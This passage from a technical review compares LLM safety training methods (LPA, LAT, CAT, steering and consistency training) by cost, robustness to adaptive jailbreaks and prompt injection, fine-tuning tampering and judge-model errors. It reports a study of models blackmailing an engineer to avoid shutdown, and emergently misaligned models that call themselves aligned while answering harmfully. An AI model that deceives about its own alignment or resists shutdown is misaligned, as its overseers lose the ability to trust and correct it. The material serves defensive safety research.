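Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions for questionnaire answers were nearly perpendicular to those for behaviour, so they could combine them. Using one of each, they shifted the models' answers and behaviour the same way in 91% of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire direction, the models described themselves as cautious while taking more risks, or the other way round, in 77% of cases.

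*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found a similar split without steering. Some emergently misaligned models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. A developer therefore cannot use an LPA-trained model's questionnaire answers to verify that it is safe.

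This is also the strongest evidence against a simple version of the shared-structure hypothesis. LPA clearly changes responses to harmful requests. If self-descriptions and behaviour were as separate for harm as they are for risk, training on "I insult people" would change little except questionnaire answers. One possible reason for the difference is that training can alter many parts of a network at once, whereas steering adds a single vector at a few layers. Another is that refusing a request is more like rejecting a statement than like playing a card game. Even two forms of risk-taking had little in common, since the directions based on a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when moved from one game to the other.

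### Generalisation of character training

Anthropic has studied the same question in its Claude models, which are larger, using much richer training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

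A dataset much less like the test worked even better for its size. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, which had brought it to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

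Training on descriptions of character (documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs) also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that explaining the principles behind it generalises better.

These findings support the general idea behind LPA, since training on character can change behaviour in situations very different from the training data. They give less support to LPA's format, because its examples contain verdicts without reasons and its 66 statements describe a character far less fully than a constitution or a story does. Both groups tested LPA mainly on harmful requests in chat. Anthropic had found that chat-based safety training was not enough once models began using tools, so an LPA-trained model could refuse such requests and still misbehave as an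 agent.

Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic can test its models far more widely than either LPA group did. LPA's effect generalised from personality statements to harmful requests, which is one demanding test, but it may prove equally narrow when tested in other situations.

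## What the methods cost in data, computation and time

LPA's main practical attraction is that it needs few resources. Le and colleagues say it needs over 1,000 times fewer training samples than earlier methods, while Merzouk and colleagues put the figure at 75 times. Both ratios compare only the number of training examples. Computation also depends on how often the model processes each example, and graphics processor (GPU) time depends on the hardware and on how much work can run in parallel. Some methods also require extra computation every time the finished model answers a user.

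The table combines figures from several groups that used different models and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. A pass is one run through the model, either forward to compute an output or backward to compute gradients.

| Method | Data | Passes in training | Training time | Extra work per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Harmful requests and everyday conversations | 165,632,000 | About 36 days on one GPU | None |
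| CAT | 500 harmful and 200,000 benign examples | 234,000 | 5–11 hours | None |
| Targeted LAT | 4,947 harmful and 165,297 benign prompts | 9 times as many as refusal training alone | 45–90 minutes | None |
| LPA | 66 statements | Depends on batch size | 5–10 minutes | None |
| Steering or capping | Answers used to find the direction | None | None | A vector operation at each chosen layer |

CAT and LPA train LoRA adapters, which a developer can merge into the model's weights after training so that it runs as fast as the original.

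### The 75-fold and 1,000-fold figures

The figure of 75 compares the harmful prompts in the LAT baseline with the statements in LPA:

$$\frac{4{,}947}{66} \approx 75$$

It leaves out the benign prompts that the LAT baseline used to keep the model useful. Including them gives a much larger ratio:

$$\frac{4{,}947 + 165{,}297}{66} \approx 2{,}580$$

Le and colleagues used rounder numbers for LAT, counting 150,000 benign and 4,500 harmful examples, about 2,340 times as many as LPA's 66. For CAT they counted 200,000 and 500, or about 3,040 times as many. Their "over 1,000" is therefore correct for both methods, though both ratios are more than double that.

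The ratio of 75 shows how many harmful prompts LPA replaces, while the ratio of 2,580 compares the total amount of text a developer must assemble. The choice between counting harmful prompts and counting all text matters even more for CAT, whose 500 harmful examples are less than eight times LPA's 66 statements.

None of these ratios measures effort well, because the benign data can come from a public collection such as UltraChat, and Sheshadri and colleagues had language models write their harmful requests and answers. LPA's more distinctive advantage is that its training data contains no harmful requests, which could help a developer who cannot collect or store such text.

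Dataset size can also overstate how much data a run uses. In the original CAT experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, each of the 780 weight updates used a batch of 64 examples, seven eighths of them benign. A run therefore used at most about 44,000 of the 200,000 benign examples in the collection.

LPA instead reuses its few statements many times. Its 30 training steps on Qwen3-8B included 480 adversary iterations and 120 weight updates. Assuming every batch held all 66 statements, each statement would need at least 600 forward and 600 backward passes, for a total of about 79,000 passes, a third of CAT's total. Smaller batches would reduce this number.

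Using less data can require more computation. CAPO, the variant of CAT without benign data, trained on only about 1,150 examples but needed 552,960 passes, 2.4 times as many as CAT. This is because CAPO repeated its examples 20 times and ran the adversary on all of them, while CAT ran it only on the harmful examples, which made up an eighth of each batch.

### Why steps are not comparable

Merzouk and colleagues needed 30 steps for LPA and about 100 for LAT, and each LAT step involves longer answers and extra fine-tuning on benign conversations. How much of the computation goes to the adversary also varies. In target-free LAT, Chen and colleagues optimise a whole set of vectors in each step, and measuring their effects once takes a separate perturbed run for each vector on each prompt.

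Counting arithmetic operations allows a better comparison. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* uses a standard estimate of two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the perturbation costs about the same. Training a small adapter costs roughly the same again, because the gradients still have to travel back through the frozen model. For a model with N parameters, one LPA step of 16 adversary iterations and 4 weight updates therefore takes about

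$$16 \times 4N + 4 \times 4N = 80N$$

operations per token, and the adversary accounts for four fifths of them. Personality statements don't make this search any cheaper per token. LPA saves computation by using fewer steps and shorter answers, and by leaving out the benign training.

Running fewer adversary iterations might save more computation in LPA. Xhonneux and colleagues cut CAPO's iterations from ten to one on Gemma and got similar robustness to GCG, with slightly larger drops in ordinary benchmark scores.

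### Training time

LPA's advantage is smaller in training time. Le and colleagues report 5 to 10 minutes for LPA and 45 to 90 for LAT, so LPA is about nine times faster at both ends of those ranges. By their figures, it is 60 to 66 times faster than CAT.

The 5 to 11 hours that Le and colleagues report for CAT is questionable. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per weight update for Mistral-7B on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and at that speed 780 updates take about 42 minutes. Different hardware, settings or training lengths could explain the gap. If CAT takes 42 minutes, LPA is only about four to eight times faster.

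### Earlier savings over prompt-level training

Most of the reduction in computation came before LPA, when researchers began perturbing embeddings or activations instead of searching for adversarial prompts. R2D2 runs five rounds of GCG for each adversarial prompt, which take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. CAT uses 10 of each per adversarial example, or about 128 times fewer passes. Over the whole training run, CAT uses about 700 times fewer passes.

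Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar ratio for LAT. Their LAT run used 9 times as much computation as refusal training without an adversary, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much, or about 730 times as much as LAT. The difference in GPU hours was only about 36-fold, because GCG tests many independent candidate prompts that a GPU can process together, while LAT's adversary must run its iterations one after another.

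Even the measured savings vary widely. Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2 on eight GPUs, and every run finished within 12 hours, so it took at most 96 GPU hours. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per R2D2 update on a single GPU, or about 870 GPU hours for 2,000 updates. When *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* compared LAT with a version of R2D2 that reuses adversarial examples, using text classifiers, R2D2 needed only 5 to 22 times as much computation per step.

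### Low-rank defence and circuit-guided surrogates

The same July 2026 paper proposes two approximations meant to reduce the computation LAT needs. The first shrinks the model used for the adversary's search, because the adversary's eight iterations take about two thirds of the computation in the version of LAT tested. The researchers run the search on a surrogate, a copy of the model without a quarter of its MLP neurons, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. To decide which neurons to keep, they multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which favours neurons that are both active and able to change the loss. The surrogate is called "circuit-guided" because it is meant to preserve the circuit, the part of the network most relevant to the attack.

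The second approximation concerns the defence. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) freezes all the original weights and learns a correction to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rh gives the activation's projections on these directions, and ReFT replaces them with the learned values Wh + b. If R contains only the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the cheerfulness example, the activation (4, 2) has a projection of 4. If the learned value is 5, ReFT adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and the activation becomes (4.6, 2.8). The experiments used 64 directions and trained at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model contains. Unlike a LoRA adapter, ReFT's correction must still be computed when the finished model is in use.

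The researchers tested the combination on classifiers, including one that judges whether a film review is positive. An attack succeeds if extra tokens at the end of the text change a correct label. GCG optimises these tokens, while RandomToken tries random ones. The table gives attack success rates on film reviews, in per cent, for full LAT and the method that uses fewer resources.

| Model | Computation saved per step | GCG | RandomToken |
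|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 2 → 15 | 0 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41% | 10 → 26 | 6 → 38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 14 → 33 | 1 → 14 |

The average saving is 29.6%, but all three models become clearly less robust. The 16% saving for Llama is what the paper's formula gives for ReFT without any pruning, so it may leave out the surrogate's contribution. The savings are also measured against LAT that updates every weight. LPA already freezes the original weights, so it would save less.

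The results were better on spam detection, where the less resource-intensive method lowered GCG's success rate on Pythia from 29% to 8%. On a password-matching task, GCG succeeded 52% of the time against that method and 88% against full LAT, so neither gave much protection.

The surrogate cannot be pruned much further. On Pythia, removing half of the neurons raised GCG's success rate to 89%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, so how the neurons are chosen matters as much as how many are removed.

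Measured time fell by 32% on Pythia but only 13% on Qwen, even though the estimated saving in computation was larger on Qwen. The researchers attribute the gap to fixed overhead, such as starting operations on the GPU and moving data in memory. Peak memory fell much more, from 56 to 15 gigabytes on Qwen, which could allow training on a smaller GPU. The researchers have not tested the method on models that generate text, so its effect on jailbreaks is unknown.

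### Tuning, testing and access

Headline ratios count only one successful training run and exclude the work needed to find its settings. Sheshadri and colleagues searched over perturbation sizes in every experiment. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU hours for all their experiments, although one CAT run takes under an hour by their timing. They list the number of settings that need careful selection as a limitation.

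A search of 100 trial runs takes about 17 hours with LPA, at 10 minutes per run, and 150 hours with LAT, at 90 minutes per run. Merzouk and colleagues reused the settings from Qwen on two other models, which avoids a new search if the results are good enough.

Le and colleagues used attack success rates to choose among their trained models, so they also had to test candidates on harmful requests. LPA trains without harmful requests, but a developer who selects models this way still needs them for testing.

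Testing can take more computation than LPA training. *Risk Under Pressure (2026)*, which studies how attack success grows with computation, reports that attacking one model on 200 harmful behaviours with one random seed typically takes about 0.5 to 1 GPU hours with PAIR and about 3 to 10 with GCG. At those rates, testing eight LPA models with GCG would take 24 to 80 GPU hours, while training them would take roughly one. Attack settings and hardware vary, but faster LPA training would hardly change the total.

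LAT and LPA also require access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, so a company can apply them to its own models, but a customer who uses a model only through an online interface cannot.

### Steering and capping

Steering and activation capping need no weight training, but they require access to activations while the model runs. Finding a direction also takes work. To find the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues generated and judged about 330,000 role-play answers per model.

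After that, the intervention must run for every token. Capping one layer with 4,096-entry activations takes about 16,000 operations per token, half to compute the projection and half to correct it. Capping eight layers takes about 131,000, which adds less than 0.001% to the roughly 16 billion operations per token in an ordinary forward pass through a model with 8 billion parameters. The percentage increase in running time could be larger because of fixed overhead like that in the ReFT timings.

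The larger practical burden is that every system running the model needs software to apply the right vector at the right layers. Anyone who downloads the model can leave the intervention out. LPA's changes are part of the weights, so every copy includes them, and removing them requires deliberately modifying the model.

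## Adaptive attacks, later fine-tuning and unreliable grading

Most attack success rates for LAT and LPA come from testing a fixed list of attack methods and having a judge model score the answers. A real attacker can study a defence, revise a prompt after each failure and, if the weights are public, retrain the model. The judge can also mis-score answers, which makes defences harder to compare.

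### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A low ASR on a fixed set of attacks gives an upper estimate of a model's safety, because attackers can go beyond that set. Even with the same attacks, they can combine them. If three methods each succeed on a different 5% of requests, each has an ASR of 5%, but someone who tries all three succeeds on 15%. Repetition has a similar effect. If a prompt works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 40 attempts is

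$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{40} \approx 0.55$$

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that a defender must withstand every attack technique because an attacker needs only one that works. Measured robustness therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows.

An adaptive evaluation uses attacks designed or optimised against the specific defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that the attacker must adapt to the defence and scale up the search as needed, and that a comprehensive test should also include human attackers. Using such attacks, they fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. They consider language model defences to be tested less well than other machine learning defences were a decade earlier. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that several defences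 that work on activations have also failed under attacks designed for them.

### Attacks covered by the LPA tests

Merzouk and colleagues describe their evaluation as only partially adaptive. Two of their five jailbreak methods, GCG and AutoPrompt, had white-box access to the defended model and could use its gradients to optimise their tokens. The researchers did not build an attack aimed at LPA's self-assessment framing, in which the model judges statements about itself, so it is unknown whether this framing creates its own weakness.

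LPA's inner adversary is also adaptive, but it is aimed at making the model agree with undesirable statements. Resisting it does not show that the model would resist an equally strong search for harmful answers.

White-box attacks can be weak too. On the LPA-trained Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded far less often than direct requests, so it missed weaknesses that those requests exposed. Its near-zero success rate on Qwen3-8B may also be partly due to the attack's weakness.

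### Activation Consistency Training

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested a related defence against an attacker trained specifically against it, using models that reason at length before answering. The defence, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), teaches a model to process a disguised harmful request as it would the plain version.

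Each training example is a pair of prompts, such as a plain request for instructions to make explosives and a version in which a chemistry professor asks for them. A frozen copy of the original model processes the plain prompt, and the model in training processes the disguised one. ACT then reduces the squared distance between their activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,t}(\text{disguised}) - h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,t}(\text{plain}) \big\rVert^2$$

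The sum covers every layer ℓ but only the tokens t that both prompts share at the end. These are usually about six tokens, including the markers that end the user's message and open the assistant's turn. If the plain prompt gives the activation (4, 2) at one of these tokens and the disguised prompt gives (1, 3), the squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10. Training might move the disguised prompt's activation to (3, 2), which reduces the squared distance to 1.

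Unlike LAT, ACT uses disguises written in ordinary text and trains the activations directly, so it doesn't need example answers or an inner adversary. But it relies on the original model recognising the plain request as harmful. If the model complies with most plain requests, as Mistral-7B did before LPA, ACT would presumably train it to comply with the disguised ones too.

The researchers compared ACT with output-level consistency training, which teaches the model to reproduce its answer to the plain prompt, including the reasoning. Both methods used about 100 pairs of harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones per model.

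For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker received the target's earlier answers and their scores, and had 40 attempts at each of 100 harmful behaviours. It succeeded on a behaviour if at least one answer had a StrongREJECT score of 0.5 or higher. The table gives success rates in per cent for fixed jailbreaks and for the adaptive attacker.

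| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: output-level | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: output-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15 |

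Testing on a fixed set of jailbreaks can understate a model's vulnerability. The undefended GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 12.2% of the fixed jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94% of behaviours. ACT and output-level training both protected the model almost completely. On Qwen3-8B, ACT was clearly better, with the attacker succeeding on 0% of behaviours, compared with 30% for output-level training. With 100 behaviours tested, the attacker's true success rate against ACT could still be as high as about 4%.

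The attacker may have been too similar to the training data to be a hard test. The disguised training prompts came from PAIR attacks or from Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that started with PAIR-style examples. Shah and colleagues did not test white-box attacks and acknowledge that they might succeed.

ACT also reduced general ability more than output-level training did. MMLU scores fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points with ACT, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points with output-level training. Qwen3-8B lost 5.3 points with ACT and GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.9.

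ACT was less successful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing for someone else. On one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against the ACT-trained Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 59.3% of test examples. With output-level training, the corresponding rates were 2.5% and 94.4%. The adaptive attacker had eight attempts per example, but repetition alone cannot explain the increases, because eight independent attempts at the fixed-injection rates would succeed at least once on only about 5% and 18% of examples.

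Without a defence, adaptive injections against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on every example. They succeeded on 57.4% with output-level training and 37.0% with ACT, whereas output-level training had done better than ACT against fixed injections. ACT's 37.0% is slightly below the 39.3% average for fixed injections on the same benchmark. As with GCG on Mistral, the optimised attack apparently failed to exploit some weaknesses that simpler attacks had exploited.

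Another experiment suggests that ACT changes the decision to refuse before the model starts reasoning. The researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with arguments for complying generated by the undefended model. The ACT-trained models still refused at least 98% of these jailbreaks, while most models with output-level training lost their robustness.

On Qwen3-8B, most of ACT's effect lay along a single direction at each layer. Adding these directions to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the ACT-trained model made it comply again. Someone who can edit the activations can therefore easily undo ACT's protection, even though it withstood attackers who could only write prompts.

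### Fine-tuning after safety training

People who download a model can fine-tune it, and some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, whether the aim is to remove safeguards or to adapt the model to a new task.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several safeguards withstand this. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models, described earlier, were trained without material on biological threats, using a filter that removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The researchers compared these models with one trained on unfiltered data, to which they applied circuit breaking with and without LAT.

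Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters to move the activations for harmful texts until they are at right angles to their original values, which disrupts how the model processes those texts. The training objective also keeps the activations for harmless texts close to their original values.

Before further training, the safeguards were about equally effective. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, while filtering did better when the model had to judge each answer separately. Adding LAT to circuit breaking made little difference overall, though it improved resistance to some prompt attacks.

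The researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. Models pretrained on filtered data resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier work, fine-tuning had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps.

Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without LAT, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. General encyclopaedia text is unlikely to have taught the models much about biological threats, so the circuit-broken models probably still had the knowledge. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues recovered much of the biology knowledge from LAT-trained models by retraining them on two examples.

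Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is still limited protection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the biology dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models less able to use such information, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of defenses withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

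Filtering training data works for specialised knowledge, whereas LPA and most LAT experiments aim to make a model refuse. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. In tests on two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, filtering helped little against fine-tuning attacks and made the model more vulnerable to prompts filled with examples. Circuit breaking was effective in these tests, so its failure to hide biology knowledge does not prove that it fails to make models refuse.

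*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal directly by subjecting 21 open models to nine attacks that change a model's weights or activations. The models included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with LAT, ReFAT and circuit breaking. For each model and attack, the researchers searched over the attack settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that make a model appear harmful but leave it too damaged to be very useful.

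Every model, including the LAT-trained version, had at least one StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR-defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before the attacks, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26 for fine-tuning on harmless data, but did not change the average for malicious attacks.

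Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples. In preliminary tests without added defences, this fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

Neither LPA group reports testing its models after further fine-tuning. Similar safeguards have proved easy to undo this way, so there is little reason to expect LPA to last longer. Fine-tuning can do this damage unintentionally, so developers who adapt an LPA-trained model to another task would need to repeat the safety tests after every round.

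### Errors by judge models

All these comparisons depend on a judge deciding which answers are harmful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked judges against 6,642 human labels. They attacked four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and collected answers that a StrongREJECT judge had classified as harmful. People then rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Only 1,437 of the answers, about 22%, were rated that high.

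The researchers then selected 2,746 of the answers, half of which human raters had marked as harmful, and tested four other judges on them. The judges did only slightly better than chance. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

Schwinn and colleagues looked only at answers that one judge had already flagged, which excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Their results show that judges are unreliable on difficult answers, but don't imply that judges misgrade half of all answers. This may explain why Souly and colleagues found that the StrongREJECT grader and the HarmBench classifier were off by only about 0.01 on average.

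Some of these difficult answers seem to engage with a request but redirect it to something harmless or omit the important information. Others are distorted because the attack has disrupted the model's writing. Style also affects judges' decisions. In earlier research cited by Schwinn and colleagues, starting an answer with an apology changed judges' preferences by up to 98%.

To correct an attack success rate for false alarms, Schwinn and colleagues multiply it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

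$$\text{corrected ASR} = \text{measured ASR} \times \text{precision}$$

An attack success rate (ASR) of 40% becomes 20% after correcting for a judge precision of 0.5. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured ASR but the lowest after correction. It generates many answers, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has a 70% chance of being flagged at least once in 40 attempts.

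The correction covers only answers that the first judge had marked harmful. The researchers did not label the answers it had considered safe, so they could not measure how many harmful answers it had missed.

False alarms matter most when a defence works well, because few attacks then succeed. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If a model gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000, the judge flags 18 of them and about 29 harmless ones, for a measured ASR of 4.7%. A model that gives half as many harmful answers still scores 3.9%. The gap between LPA's average ASR of 2.3% on Llama 3 and LAT's 1.3% is therefore too small to rank the two methods without human checks.

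Judges may also make different errors on different defences. Suppose one defence has a measured ASR of 10% and a judge precision of 0.3, while another has an ASR of 6% and a precision of 0.8. Multiplying each ASR by its precision gives corrected rates of 3.0% and 4.8%, which reverses the ranking. This could happen if one defence makes a model redirect requests and another makes it refuse plainly. Schwinn and colleagues did not test defended models, so the size of this problem for LAT and LPA is unknown. They warn that circuit breaking could make judging harder because it can make a model produce nonsense.

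Using several judges does not solve the problem, because on some behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first, and correcting for precision. They also identified 41 easier-to-judge behaviours, on which average accuracy rose to 70%. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that people should ideally check some of their LPA results.

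### Model size, conversations and agents

The LPA experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Merzouk and colleagues say it is untested whether 66 statements are enough for larger models. Several recent versions of LAT were also tested only on models of about this size. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their adversary removes the refusal feature, much as in ReFAT.

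*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses LAT to prevent leaks as part of a larger research system. It applied LAT to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used the same settings for all three of the system's applications. The evaluation also used separate models to monitor and paraphrase text, so the system did not rely on LAT alone.

Researchers have tested steering and consistency training on larger models. Lu and colleagues capped activations in Llama 3.3 70B, and Yap steered a 35-billion-parameter model that could search the web and run code. Shah and colleagues note that Alex Irpan and colleagues tested both forms of consistency training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial models. Output-level training worked slightly better on that model, the opposite of most results on reasoning models. These experiments do not show whether any company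 uses LAT, LPA or trait steering in a product.

Most LAT and LPA tests use single harmful requests. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts over several rounds, but this is different from a long conversation in which the model's persona gradually changes, as Lu and colleagues observed in therapy-like conversations. LPA might reduce such changes because it trains a model to keep its personality under perturbation, but neither group tested this.

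Agents face further risks because they read material from strangers and can act on it. Shah and colleagues tested prompt injection only in single exchanges without tools, and they list testing on agents as future work. Even in that simpler setting, the adaptive attacker often defeated ACT. An agent that refuses every harmful request from its user could still follow a harmful instruction hidden in a web page, and the LPA tests did not cover that case.
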